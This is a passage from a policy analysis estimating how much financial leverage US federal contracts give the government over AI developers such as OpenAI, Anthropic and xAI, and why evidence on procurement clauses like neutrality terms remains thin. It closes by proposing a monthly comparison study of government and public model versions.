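No public total exists for what each developer earns from the federal government, so any estimate is rough. The largest direct agreements with known values are the four the Pentagon made in 2025, each capped at $200 million. If all of them run for two years, as Anthropic's did, each could bring in at most $100 million a year. The civilian deals at $1 or less add almost nothing.

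| Annual revenue | A company of about that size | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | OpenAI in 2025 | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | A developer about four times larger | 0.2% |
| $400 billion | Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2025 | 0.03% |

The Pentagon may have spent much less than the ceiling, but the estimate also leaves out classified work and sales through cloud companies and resellers, which could be substantial. Even if federal sales were five times the estimate, they would have been only about 4% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The share was probably higher at xAI, which had far smaller AI sales that year. Its current owner, SpaceX, also depends heavily on government launch contracts, so officials have other ways to press it.

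Suppose a developer earns $100 million from the government and $12.9 billion from everyone else, and an agency wants it to change its main model. If the change drives away more than about 0.8% of the other business, the developer loses money by agreeing. It would pay for a few more tests or a separate version, which might cost a few million dollars. It would also make a change that its other customers wanted anyway. Political neutrality may be such a change, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether the government caused it.

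The government has more influence over some of the contractors between it and model developers than over the developers themselves, although these contractors can't retrain the developers' models. Palantir, for example, builds other companies' models into its software and received roughly two-fifths of its 2024 revenue from federal agencies.

Revenue also understates the government's power over developers. Anthropic estimated that all the penalties in its dispute with the Pentagon would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least twenty times the maximum annual value of its agreement. Most of that estimated loss came from the effect on its private customers. The government has the most leverage when it uses measures that reach beyond its own purchases, but courts are also most likely to strike down those measures.

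### Why the evidence is thin

M-26-04 is only a year old and the clauses from the Department of Energy and GSA are newer, whereas Simcoe and Toffel had eight years of data and Miller had 27. Agencies have also carried out their instructions late, so researchers often can't tell when a requirement entered a contract.

The rules also keep changing. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked GSA to remove its neutrality terms, and within two months most of them were gone. A developer that began retraining its model in March to suit the first draft would have wasted its money. It makes sense for developers to wait when rules change this quickly, so the lack of visible change in 2026 doesn't prove that a stable rule would also fail.

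Developers for comparison are hard to find because nearly all the leading American ones sell to the federal government. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek do little or no business with it, but they differ from OpenAI in many other ways. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice also began to apply at about the same time, so a developer that published more about its testing in 2026 could have done so for any of several reasons. The small improvement in AI medical device summaries after 2021 is hard to interpret because it, too, could have had several causes.

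The contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders rarely know which version of a clause a developer signed, what the developer sent the agency, or whether anyone there read it.

Researchers could run a better study by sending the same few thousand questions every month to the public and government versions of each model, and to models from developers with no federal business. If a clause mattered, only the models it covers should change after it takes effect. If only the government versions changed, the clause would have affected the models developers sell to the government but not the ones they offer the public. GSA already has the right to run tests like these on the models it buys under its clause, but outside researchers would need it to publish the results and the date the new terms entered each contract.
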